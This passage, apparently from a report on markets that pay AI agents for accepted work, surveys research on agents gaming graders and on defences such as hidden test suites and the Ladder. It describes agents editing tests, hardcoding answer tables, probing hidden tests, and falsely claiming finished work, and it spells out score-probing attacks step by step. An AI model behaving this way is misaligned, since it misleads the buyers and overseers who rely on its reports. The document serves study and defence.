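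Thaman also logs attempts to crash the grader or make it run out of time. These attempts earned nothing in the benchmark because it treats a missing verdict as a failure. They could succeed under a contract that treats a missing verdict as acceptance, such as one that releases payment automatically when a deadline passes.

### Persuading an AI judge

An AI judge can detect a muddled argument or a badly drawn chart that nobody wrote a test for. But Shi and colleagues found that AI judges have nearly the opposite weaknesses to programmatic checks, which are small programs that open a piece of work and test it.

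| | Programmatic checks | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same work, same score? | Yes | Not always |
| Can the worker talk it round? | No | Yes |
| What it can assess | Only what someone wrote a check for | Also layout, reasoning and nuance |
| Typical false acceptance | Passes faults that no check covers | Gives credit for things it could not verify |
| Typical false rejection | Fails a correct solution that took an unexpected route | Misjudges good work |

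To test how much graders miss, Shi and colleagues corrupted the most important number in each finished document from 38 office tasks. None of the 38 programmatic graders failed the corrupted document, and 25 gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the error but averaged it with the correct parts, so the score fell by at most 10.7%. All 38 had passed the usual check of giving full marks to a correct answer.

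The judge gave three identical copies of one piece of work scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175. A worker that could resubmit would therefore have a reason to send the same work again in the hope of a higher score. In another task, the software that passed a financial memo to the judge left out the charts. The judge marked the items about the charts correct while stating that it could not verify them.

Formatting can also sway an AI judge. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five AI judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and bullet points. The bias score was the share of pairs in which a judge preferred the formatted answer minus the share in which it preferred the plain one. Scores ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the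 time, while four of the five AI judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

Padding answers worked less reliably. Three judges preferred answers padded to nearly three times the length, one was roughly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones. A worker would need to know which model was judging, or find out by trial and error. Soumik's judges chose between two answers, and the effect may be smaller when a judge marks a single submission against written criteria.

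False claims of completion do more harm than decoration, because the buyer may act on them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 customer-service conversations from a benchmark that also records what the agent did in the database. The agent failed in 1,730 of them, and in about 36% of those it told the customer the job was done. For instance, an agent might announce a $686 refund when the database shows none.

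Advani then tested whether five AI judges could tell these false claims from real successes. Each judge's score was the chance that it found a randomly chosen false claim more suspicious than a randomly chosen success, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65, even when given the task's full requirements. The judges treated confident language as evidence of success and were harsher on agents that admitted failure than on agents that falsely claimed success. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, the judges changed their verdict in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

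If a judge like this decides who gets paid, a worker that has failed can improve its chances by lying. Zendesk's billing check also relies on a language model that reads the conversation, but Advani did not test it, and the newest judges in the study came out in 2025.

Newer agents still make false claims. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing collections of files, for example in a security audit of a billing service. The instructions put no pressure on the agents to mislead anyone, and all the files fit in each model's working memory. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap.

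Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. A buyer of one of these incomplete audits would pay for a document that says the whole system was checked. Smyth and colleagues could tell that agents had skipped files because they had a record of what each agent opened, but a judge that saw only the document could not.

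### Shaping the recorded outcome

When a customer's silence counts as success, as it does for Fin, the buyer may end up paying for a conversation the customer gave up on. The AI can also influence whether the customer stops replying.

Sometimes the buyer also pays for work its own staff did. In February 2025, bosbeest, an Intercom customer, complained in the company's forum that staff would see a wrong answer from Fin and correct it before the person could ask for a human. Intercom still billed this as an assumed resolution. The company later confirmed, replying to bosbeest in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, that a message from a human colleague does not by itself prevent the charge. The charge depends on whether the person asks for further help, and they have no reason to ask if staff have already corrected the answer.

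Intercom does not normally charge when someone asks for a human. But according to Sher, a buyer can have Fin collect more information before the handover, and if the person then stops replying without providing it, Intercom marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. An extra question can therefore turn a free handover into a paid resolution. The buyer chooses whether to turn this setting on, and may have good reasons to, since staff work faster when they already have the details.

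SparrowDesk, a support platform, counts 24 hours of silence after its AI's last reply as a resolution and bills for it. Intercom deducts the charge if someone returns to the same conversation, but a user in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026) noted that this misses people who email the company three days later.

These cases arise from what the operator counts as an outcome, so better tests of the answer would not fix them. The buyer would instead have to match conversations with later emails, calls and refunds, which the seller may not have access to.

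### Gaming, honest error and valid shortcuts

A strange solution may be a good one. Suppose a supplier's invoices carry a hidden machine-readable copy of their contents, and a worker writes a program that reads this copy instead of the printed page. The operator expected something else, but the rows are right and the program costs less to run, so the worker has not gamed the grader. If only the 20 test invoices carried the hidden copy, the program would pass the test but fail on every other invoice.

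Another worker might make an honest mistake and read 03/04 as 3 April when the supplier means 4 March. If no test invoice has an ambiguous date, the grader falsely accepts the program and the buyer gets wrong dates.

The operator can check the quality of the work by running it on new invoices. This exposes both the misread dates and the answer table, but the operator needs evidence of what the worker did to learn why either program failed. Sometimes the submission contains that evidence, as when a table of the 20 published answers shows that the worker cheated deliberately. In other cases only a log of the worker's actions can show what happened, and in a paid market the seller usually holds the log.

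Shi and colleagues warn against treating a weak grader as proof that a worker cheated. A flag from an automatic detector is not proof either. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs and found three false alarms, in which agents had listed the contents of a folder but never used the answers inside. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding model, treats some detector hits only as reasons to look further. It also distinguishes reward hacking, the usual name for gaming in AI training, from failures caused by limited ability, time limits or file format.

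Researchers disagree about whether an act can count as gaming when the work turns out well. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any edit to the test files as reward hacking, even if the final answer is correct, but allows agents to read the tests. That rule is sensible as a policy for workers. A payer would still want the correct program, but could no longer rely on the edited tests to confirm that it was correct.

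The choice of definition changes the figures. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) divides unearned passes into violations and neutral cases. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had ten violations and no neutral cases among the 78 results that the audit compared. Claude Fable 5.1 had two of each among 67. Counting neutral cases as violations would double Fable 5.1's total to four and leave Sol's at ten.

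None of these definitions requires an intention to cheat. CAISI argues that the evaluator's intent is what matters for a benchmark, because an unintended solution spoils the measurement whatever the model understood. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying deceit. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models that had tried to cheat called the action wrong less than half the time when asked about it. Some may have misunderstood the rules. A worker's own admission or denial of cheating is therefore weak evidence.

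Intent does not change the buyer's loss on a single job, but it affects how the worker is likely to behave on the next one. A worker that made an honest mistake will probably correct it when told, while one that copied answers to save $3 has the same reason to do it again.

Terminal-Bench makes a similar distinction in the rules for its public leaderboard. If a model exploits a loophole, such as finding a solution online, that attempt scores zero. If the people who submitted the agent gave it the answers or altered the benchmark, the organisers remove the whole entry and decide case by case whether to allow another. One company hid encrypted solutions inside its agent and later apologised publicly. Another uploaded the test files with its agent and said it was an accident. The organisers removed that entry too, but invited the company to resubmit.

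## How often AI systems game graders

No market that pays for completed work appears to have published how often its workers game the grader. The closest evidence comes from benchmark runs and one experiment with paid people.

### Passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 programs from written specifications. The programs ranged from a reader for a common data format, which takes about 1,500 lines of code, to the core of an operating system, which takes about 110,000. As they worked, agents could run visible tests that each covered a single feature. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. In the database task, for instance, one visible test joins two tables and another groups rows, while a hidden test does both in one query.

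They subtract the share of hidden tests a program passes from the share of visible tests it passes. A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden tests has a gap of 38 percentage points. Every task has a reference program that passes both sets, so it is possible to get full marks with a gap of zero.

Over roughly 2,000 runs, models of very different strength all came close to full marks on the visible tests, and only the hidden tests separated them. The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues also fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, which one run in ten exceeds. It rises by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code (the abstract says 28). The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.21,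 so code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Still, the visible score was least informative on the largest jobs, which are presumably also the most expensive to buy.

The agents worked under three search methods for choosing which version of a program to develop further. Linear revises one program repeatedly and delivers the last version. Autoresearch also revises one program but keeps the version with the best visible score. AIDE branches into several versions and expands the most promising. Anthropic's Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 points under all three. OpenAI's Codex did best on the hidden tests with AIDE and had its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode, an open-source agent, had its largest gap with AIDE. The researchers work at Weco AI, which develops AIDE, so they had an interest in the comparison, but the results don't consistently favour their method.

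Giving agents more search steps did not close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. In an earlier study by the same team, reprinted in an appendix, agents tried to speed up small pieces of graphics-processor code. The gap between success on the isolated speed test and success in a full workload grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. That study counts any isolated speed-up that fails to speed up the full workload as reward hacking, which would include an honest improvement too small to matter.

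In the most blatant case, Codex was asked to write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through a compiler already on the machine and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" recognised each test program and printed the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE discarded it in favour of the table, which scored higher on the visible tests. An operator that paid for 95% on the visible tests would also have chosen the table.

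### How much of the gap is lack of skill

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, but deliberate exploits like the table were rare. Most failing programs either missed unusual cases or had features that worked alone but broke in combination. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a join. A mediocre programmer who wasn't trying to game the tests might well have written the same code, since combining features is harder than building them one at a time.

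Weaker models, as measured by a general-knowledge exam called MMLU, also had larger gaps. They could be gaming more, or they could equally be able to manage single features but not whole systems. We can't tell which from the gap alone.

In a further experiment, the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set. If agents had neglected combinations only because no visible test rewarded them, the gap should have shrunk. It fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others, which suggests that the agents on those tasks lacked the skill to make features work together.

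A compiler that nobody had tuned to SpecBench also showed a gap between visible and hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.6 had written it under human supervision, using different tests. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. The 14.5-point gap arose mostly because the compiler accepted invalid programs. The hidden set contains 61 tests that check whether a compiler rejects such programs, while the visible tests cover ordinary language features. So some of the measured gap comes from requirements that are in the specification but have no visible test, which an agent can miss without exploiting anything.

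The gap between visible and hidden test scores can also hide failure, because a program that fails every test in both sets has a gap of zero. A buyer should therefore look at the hidden score first. The reason for a gap matters when the operator chooses a remedy, because a penalty for cheating will not help a model that lacks the skill to write a database.

### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes skill as a factor by making honest success impossible. It alters the tests for existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written description. One version changes a single expected answer, so a function that should return 4 must return 5 to pass. The other requires the function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. The instructions tell agents to follow the description, so any pass counts as cheating.

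GPT-5 gamed the tests on 76% of SWE-bench bug fixes when one test was altered to expect a wrong answer, and on 54% when the tests were altered to contradict each other. On self-contained programming puzzles with one wrong expected answer, it did so only 2.9% of the time. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote a value that counted as equal to anything, or a function that counted the tests' calls and changed its answer accordingly.

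The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models cheated on puzzles with contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest instruction and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The loosest instruction also told the model to "pass all tests", so some of that cheating came from following one of two conflicting instructions. OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strictest instruction. On the SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

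Letting agents end the job by flagging it for a human helped more there. GPT-5's gaming rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. These agents lost nothing by stopping, whereas a worker paid only for accepted work would lose its fee unless the operator also paid for justified flags.

Hiding the tests from agents cut cheating to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still write special code to pass them.

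These rates apply only to jobs whose tests contradict the specification. If 2% of an operator's jobs had such tests, a worker that cheated on 76% of those jobs would cheat on about 1.5% of all jobs. The newest models in the experiment, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025.

### Tasks with an optional shortcut

In the Reward Hacking Benchmark, where o3 copied answers from the grader's file, agents can also finish every task honestly. Thaman tested 13 models, up to Claude Opus 4.5, and counted the runs in which they took a shortcut, whether or not the final answer was right. He also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts. Five of the models show the range:

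| Model | Tasks completed correctly | Runs with a shortcut, standard tasks | Runs with a shortcut, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models took more shortcuts on the hard tasks, where an honest solution needed a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The two DeepSeek models share a base model, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning. This suggests that such training encourages gaming, although the two models' training differed in other ways.

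Restricting access worked better in Thaman's study than in ImpossibleBench. Thaman moved answer files out of reach, protected the grading code and checked intermediate steps. Across all models, the share of runs with a shortcut fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

The small percentages need caution. Thaman describes ten instances of each task family with six steps each, or about 60 observations per model and family. A single shortcut would therefore give a rate of 1.7%, yet he reports 0.4% for DeepSeek-V3 on one family, which is hard to reconcile with that sample. This discrepancy is much too small to explain the difference between o3 and the Claude models, but the order of the models near zero means little.

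In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) found far more gaming in newer models. In one task, agents predict a number for each row of a table, and the same sources of data, such as customers, appear in both the training data and the public test. An agent can score well on the public test by looking up a customer's earlier numbers, but the lookup fails on a hidden test that contains only new customers. Across three such tasks, AI judges classified 57.1% of the results from seven agents as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%, partly because it often recorded no experiments.

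The basic instructions told agents to raise the public score and did not mention new customers. A shop that wants forecasts for its regular customers would be happy with the lookup, so this may not have been gaming. Prasad and colleagues partly answer this objection with a second set of instructions that warned against exactly this kind of overlap. With the warning, the average rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Firms therefore can't assume that adding "do not cheat" to their instructions will work as well as it did for GPT-5 on puzzles.

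### One model with three different scores

METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. It tested the model in June to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The test suite contains over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

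METR's estimate depended on what it did with those runs:

| Runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting every cheating run as a failure may understate what the model could do honestly. Discarding those runs removes all the data for several of the longer, most informative tasks. An operator that pays on the grader's verdict alone is in effect using the figure in the last row, where the model appears at least 24 times as capable as under METR's usual rule.

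OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. METR also notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR has since revised its tests. The revised tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The June figures are therefore not directly comparable with newer ones.

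### People who expect an AI judge

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, studied paid human workers. In November 2024, they hired 208 people online to write captions for 20 everyday photographs. They told about half that a person would judge the captions, and the rest that ChatGPT would. Everyone received $8, plus $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its picture. Afterwards, ChatGPT and three graduate students graded every caption out of 9.

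| | Expected a human judge | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from the students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected an AI judge wrote more in less time and pasted in text twice as often. It is less clear whether their work was worse. ChatGPT gave them lower grades, but the students gave them slightly higher ones. When Almog and colleagues compared captions of equal length, both gave them lower grades. That comparison is debatable because longer captions tend to contain more detail, so it leaves out part of what these people delivered by choosing to write more.

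The experiment also doesn't show that they successfully gamed ChatGPT. Length raised the grades students gave about twice as much as those ChatGPT gave, so padding a caption would have worked better on the students.

The result may apply to the people who run an AI worker and decide how carefully to check a job before submitting it. It is weaker evidence about the AI model itself. People in the experiment said that a high score from a human made them happier than one from ChatGPT, and Almog and colleagues suggest that this may explain the extra care. We have no reason to assume that a language model has the same motive. The payment also differed, since it rewarded the best captions rather than every acceptable one.

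Operators will be tempted to use AI judges anyway because they are cheaper. Grading all the captions with ChatGPT cost $11.67 plus a day of programming, while grading them with the students cost $6,480.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

Two newer comparisons show how much a rate depends on the test. On CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11% probability of cheating and xAI's Grok 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The same Claude model gamed the tests 4.1% of the time when the security company Gray Swan assessed it, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself, though UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models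 bypass evaluations less often* says it developed 12 other new tests with Nvidia, whose models it also assesses.

The experiments count different things:

| Experiment | Newest models include | What the figure counts | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecBench | Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Visible pass rate minus hidden pass rate | Up to 100 points |
| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | Passes on tasks with no honest solution | 54% and 76% for GPT-5 on real software |
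| Reward Hacking Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.5 | Runs with a shortcut, right answer or not | 0% to 13.9% on standard tasks |
| BaitBench | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Results that AI judges call reward hacking | 20.8% to 76.1% |

Averaging these figures would be misleading because they measure different behavior under different conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the Reward Hacking Benchmark and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.1% on BaitBench, but that doesn't mean the newer model is less honest. A model may refuse to open a grader's answer file and still exploit a pattern in data it was told to use. CAISI's much lower shares come from ordinary benchmark runs in which nobody had planted a shortcut.

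The share of accepted work that is gamed also depends heavily on how many jobs offer a shortcut. Suppose a worker takes half of the shortcuts it meets, always passes when it does, and passes 80% of the jobs it does honestly. If 5% of 1,000 jobs offer a shortcut, the worker games 25 and passes 780 honestly, so 3% of the accepted work is gamed. If every job offers one, it games 500 and passes 400 honestly, so the share rises to 56% even though the worker is no more willing to cheat.

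### Do stronger models game more?

SpecBench found smaller gaps in stronger models, while Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more. Both can be right, because greater skill helps a model to do the job honestly and also to find a way round the tests. Suppose that two models always try honest work first and look for a shortcut only if it fails:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
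|---|---|---|
| Succeeds honestly on ordinary jobs | 60% | 95% |
| Finds a shortcut after failing | 20% | 80% |
| Gamed jobs out of 100 ordinary ones | 8 | 4 |
| Gamed jobs out of 100 with no honest solution | 20 | 80 |

The stronger model is four times as good at finding shortcuts as the weaker one, but it games half as many ordinary jobs because it can usually complete them honestly. No model can complete an impossible job honestly, so how often it games those jobs depends only on how good it is at finding shortcuts.

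Harder tasks can lead to more gaming or less, depending on whether the difficulty also makes the shortcut harder. Thaman's harder tasks required more honest work but left the shortcuts as they were, and gaming rose. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. They suggest that a model must understand a complicated program before it can cheat on it, which would make the shortcut more work too.

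Skill only partly explains how often models take shortcuts, because some take them when they don't need to. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of Thaman's tasks, but on the standard versions Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts and o3 took them in 11.8% of runs. Zhong and colleagues found that Anthropic's newer, more capable models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Training and instructions evidently affect whether a model uses a shortcut once it has found one.

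Paying more for higher scores can also give an agent a reason to cheat even when it can do the job. In two of BaitBench's tasks, for example, the shortcut scores higher than honest prediction can. A flat price for passing removes that reason if honest work can reach the pass mark.

Operators also post different jobs as models improve. If the stronger model in the example moves on to jobs it can do honestly only 60% of the time, it will game 32 of every 100, four times as many as the weaker model did at the same rate of honest success. Gaming can therefore increase across a market even while each new model games less on the old jobs.

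## Tests the worker never sees

An operator can defeat the table of copied invoice answers by grading on invoices the worker has not seen. It still publishes the 20 examples, but it bases payment on a second, secret set of tests, called held-out items. The table contains none of these invoices, so it fails and the worker loses the $1 it spent.

### Building a hidden suite

A hidden test should require only what the specification states or clearly implies. An honest worker can't see the test, so it has to guess any extra requirement. If the specification doesn't name the output file and the test opens "rows.csv", the operator will reject correct programs that use another name.

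Hidden items should also combine requirements that the published examples show one at a time, as SpecBench's hidden tests do. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents learn from experience on business tasks, does this in 24 groups, each with five training tasks and five held-out ones. It spreads simple rules across the training tasks, recombines them in the held-out tasks, and specifies which scored points depend on something the training tasks showed. If the held-out tasks repeated the training procedure, an agent could pass by reusing a template. If they had nothing in common with it, a failure would not show whether the agent can learn. In the invoice job, one published example could contain a refund and another a foreign currency, and a hidden item could contain a refund in a foreign currency.

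A small program can generate new invoices for every submission, with random names, dates and amounts, along with the correct rows for each. But new items can resemble old ones too closely. Prasad and colleagues note that test information can reach a model through near-duplicates that a search for identical text doesn't catch. For example, if a hidden invoice differs from a published one only in its invoice number, a program with an answer table could match the other fields and print the stored rows.

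The operator then has to keep the items out of the worker's reach. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) compared the software that runs coding agents using a private suite of 256 programming tasks, 179 from four private codebases and 77 from programming contests. The contest problems all appeared after 2 March 2026, at least 30 days after the latest training cutoff among the main models. The agents worked on copies of the code that never contained the hidden tests or reference solutions, and a separate grader later extracted each agent's changes and tested them in isolation. Arjmandi claims only documented cutoffs and private origins, since he can't rule out that a model saw the material some other way. The K Prize, a coding contest, collected its test problems only after entries had closed, which suits a contest with a deadline better than a market that posts jobs every day.

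*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) hides written criteria instead of software tests. The benchmark has 60 software tasks and 1,287 criteria, and the grader is an AI agent that reads the worker's log, runs its code and judges each criterion. The grader runs in the same container (an isolated software environment) that the worker used, which is less safe than grading on a separate, secure machine. The benchmark therefore copies the criteria in only after the worker has finished, blocks web access, and removes any code history later than the starting point. It also records signs of tampering.

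Before using a test suite, the operator should check that a reference solution passes and an empty submission fails. Arjmandi ran both checks on every grading environment, using the original code as the empty submission, and found one faulty reference solution. He also required repeated grading to give the same verdict. His first full grading run still produced 85 errors because a disk had filled up, and he had to regrade 114 submissions. In a market, each of those errors might have left a worker unpaid.

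These checks can't detect a test that depends on the reference solution's private details, because the reference solution always passes it. About 30 of Arjmandi's repository tasks have tests that import internal parts of the code by exact name, which lowers pass rates for reasons unrelated to the job's difficulty. An operator could find such tests by asking someone who has seen only the specification to write a second solution. Similarly, Heiner and colleagues have several agents attempt each task many times, then check whether the criteria cover the range of responses.

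### How many tests, and how many attempts

The answer table fails every hidden test, but a worker can game the grader more cleverly. Suppose that for $1 it can write a program that guesses the rows from a few surface patterns and gets each hidden invoice right with probability 0.95. The buyer can't use this program, because with one invoice in 20 wrong, someone would have to check them all. If the operator requires all m hidden items to pass, and the program's errors on them are independent, it passes with probability 0.95^m. Its expected profit from one attempt is therefore

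$10 × 0.95^m − $1

Honest work earns $6 if it always passes. The gamed program earns an average of $6.35 with six hidden items and $5.98 with seven, so at least seven are needed to make honest work pay better.

Real tests sometimes fail good work, though, so the last column of the table assumes that each hidden item wrongly fails an honestly written program with probability 0.005.

| Hidden items | Chance that the gamed program passes | Gaming profit | Honest profit, no false rejections | Honest profit, 0.5% false rejections per item |
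|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | $8.50 | $6.00 | $5.95 |
| 7 | 69.8% | $5.98 | $6.00 | $5.66 |
| 9 | 63.0% | $5.30 | $6.00 | $5.56 |
| 20 | 35.8% | $2.58 | $6.00 | $5.05 |
| 45 | 9.9% | $0.01 loss | $6.00 | $3.98 |

With these small errors in the tests, the operator needs nine items instead of seven. It needs 45 items to make gaming lose money, and with that many, an honest worker goes unpaid on a fifth of its jobs.

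All of these figures assume a single attempt. If each attempt costs $1 and uses seven fresh items, allowing one retry raises the expected profit from gaming to $7.79. With unlimited attempts, the gamed program needs 1 / 0.698, or about 1.43, attempts on average to pass. The worker always gets paid in the end, so it spends $1.43 and earns $8.57 on average. The operator would then need 28 hidden items per attempt to bring that profit below $6. If the worker can resubmit the same program for free, no number of items is enough, because it pays $1 once and can keep trying until it gets an easy set.

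If the grader reuses the same hidden tests for every attempt, a worker can't resubmit an unchanged program until it passes by luck. But the worker learns something about those tests from each rejection, which it can use to improve its next attempt.

### Learning the answers from the scores

A worker can learn hidden answers from its scores without ever seeing a test. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on machine-learning contests in which entrants predict hidden yes-or-no labels and see a score after each submission:

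1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Record the score of each list.
3. Discard the lists that got fewer than half the answers right.
4. For each question, give the answer that most of the remaining lists gave.

A random list of 1,000 yes-or-no answers gets about 500 right, give or take 16. The lists that score above half average about 51.3% right. Their errors are mostly unrelated, so a majority vote among hundreds of these lists is right much more often than any one of them. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, also keeps the low-scoring lists and reverses every answer in them. On 1,000 hidden labels, his score rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions.

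The attacker learns nothing about the task itself. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the contest scored entrants on 4,000 of 12,000 labels, and the attacker's final list did no better than chance on the other 8,000. Kaggle, which hosts such contests, rounded its scores to five decimal places, but this doesn't prevent the attack, because with 4,000 labels it works even if each score is off by 1.6 percentage points.

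Showing only ranks doesn't stop the attack either. Zheng describes a worker with two accounts who submits random answers from one, then changes a single answer and submits from the other. Whichever account ranks higher had the right answer to that question. The worker can learn every right answer by repeating this for each question.

A software grader that reports which hidden tests failed reveals much more than one that reports only whether the work was accepted or refused. A worker that learns it failed tests 3, 8, 11 and 17 can make one change at a time until its program passes all four. Suppose instead that the grader reports only a refusal, and that a bad program passes each of 20 hidden tests with probability 0.8, independently of the others. It then passes all 20 about 1.2% of the time. Because the worker can't fit its next program to particular tests, the chance that at least one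 of ten such programs passes is at most ten times 1.2%, or about 12%.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues prove a general version of this argument in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). If all the feedback so far fits into k bits, it has at most 2^k possible values, so the chance of a misleading result rises by a factor of at most 2^k. Three reports on 20 separate items amount to 60 bits, which is enough that the bound no longer guarantees anything.

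### Giving feedback that leaks less

Kaggle uses one part of its hidden data for the public scores that entrants see during the contest and the other part for the final ranking. An operator can likewise keep one hidden suite for practice and another for payment, and return only a verdict from the second. Workers can still overfit to the practice suite, but doing so won't get them paid.

Blum and Hardt's own remedy, called the Ladder, makes the public scores harder to exploit:

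1. The host remembers the best score it has shown the entrant so far.
2. It grades the new submission privately.
3. If the new score beats the old one by more than a set margin, the host shows it, rounded to the nearest multiple of that margin.
4. Otherwise, it shows the old score again.

With a margin of 0.01, the displayed score can rise only about 100 times, however many submissions the entrant makes. This limits the number of possible feedback histories, so an ordinary statistical bound can cover all of them at once. For k submissions and n hidden items, the error in the displayed score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Under ordinary scoring, the error from the attack above grows with √(k/n), so 100 times as many submissions can make it ten times as large. No method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(k)/n).

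The Ladder showed only a small bias when Blum and Hardt attacked it in simulation. They also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle had. Entrants had barely overfitted in that contest, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest but doesn't test whether it can correct the ranking when entrants game the scores.

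A grader that pays for work usually has too few tests for this guarantee. Zheng estimates that the Ladder needs about 1,000 hidden items for scores accurate to within 0.1, and a million for 0.01. By the same rule, 20 invoices would give scores accurate only to within about 0.37, so a program that handles half of all invoices correctly could score 87%.

Blum and Hardt also offer a version that calculates its margin from how much the results of two successive submissions vary. Zheng broke it by submitting half ones and half zeros, then swapping a single one and zero each time. The attack seems to work because the margin shrinks when two submissions are nearly identical. Correcting two answers raises the score by 2/n, while the margin is only about 1.4/n.

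The Ladder protects only one account at a time, which is a more serious problem for a market. Zheng shows that its error bound grows with the cube root of the number of accounts a participant uses. If a worker opens a new account for every submission, the Ladder gives no more protection than ordinary scoring. Blum and Hardt suggest keeping one record for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each entrant, which works even when people use several accounts. A marketplace that pays every acceptable submission has no ranks, so it would have to make new identities difficult or expensive to create, or track the firm behind each account.

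Dwork and colleagues let an analyst reuse a hidden set in a different way. In their method, Thresholdout, the analyst can see one set of data but not the other. In the invoice job, these would be the published examples and the hidden ones. For each program, the operator would do the following:

1. Compare the program's average score on the published invoices with its average on the hidden ones.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, with a little random noise added, report the published score.
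3. If they differ by more, report the hidden score with noise added and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

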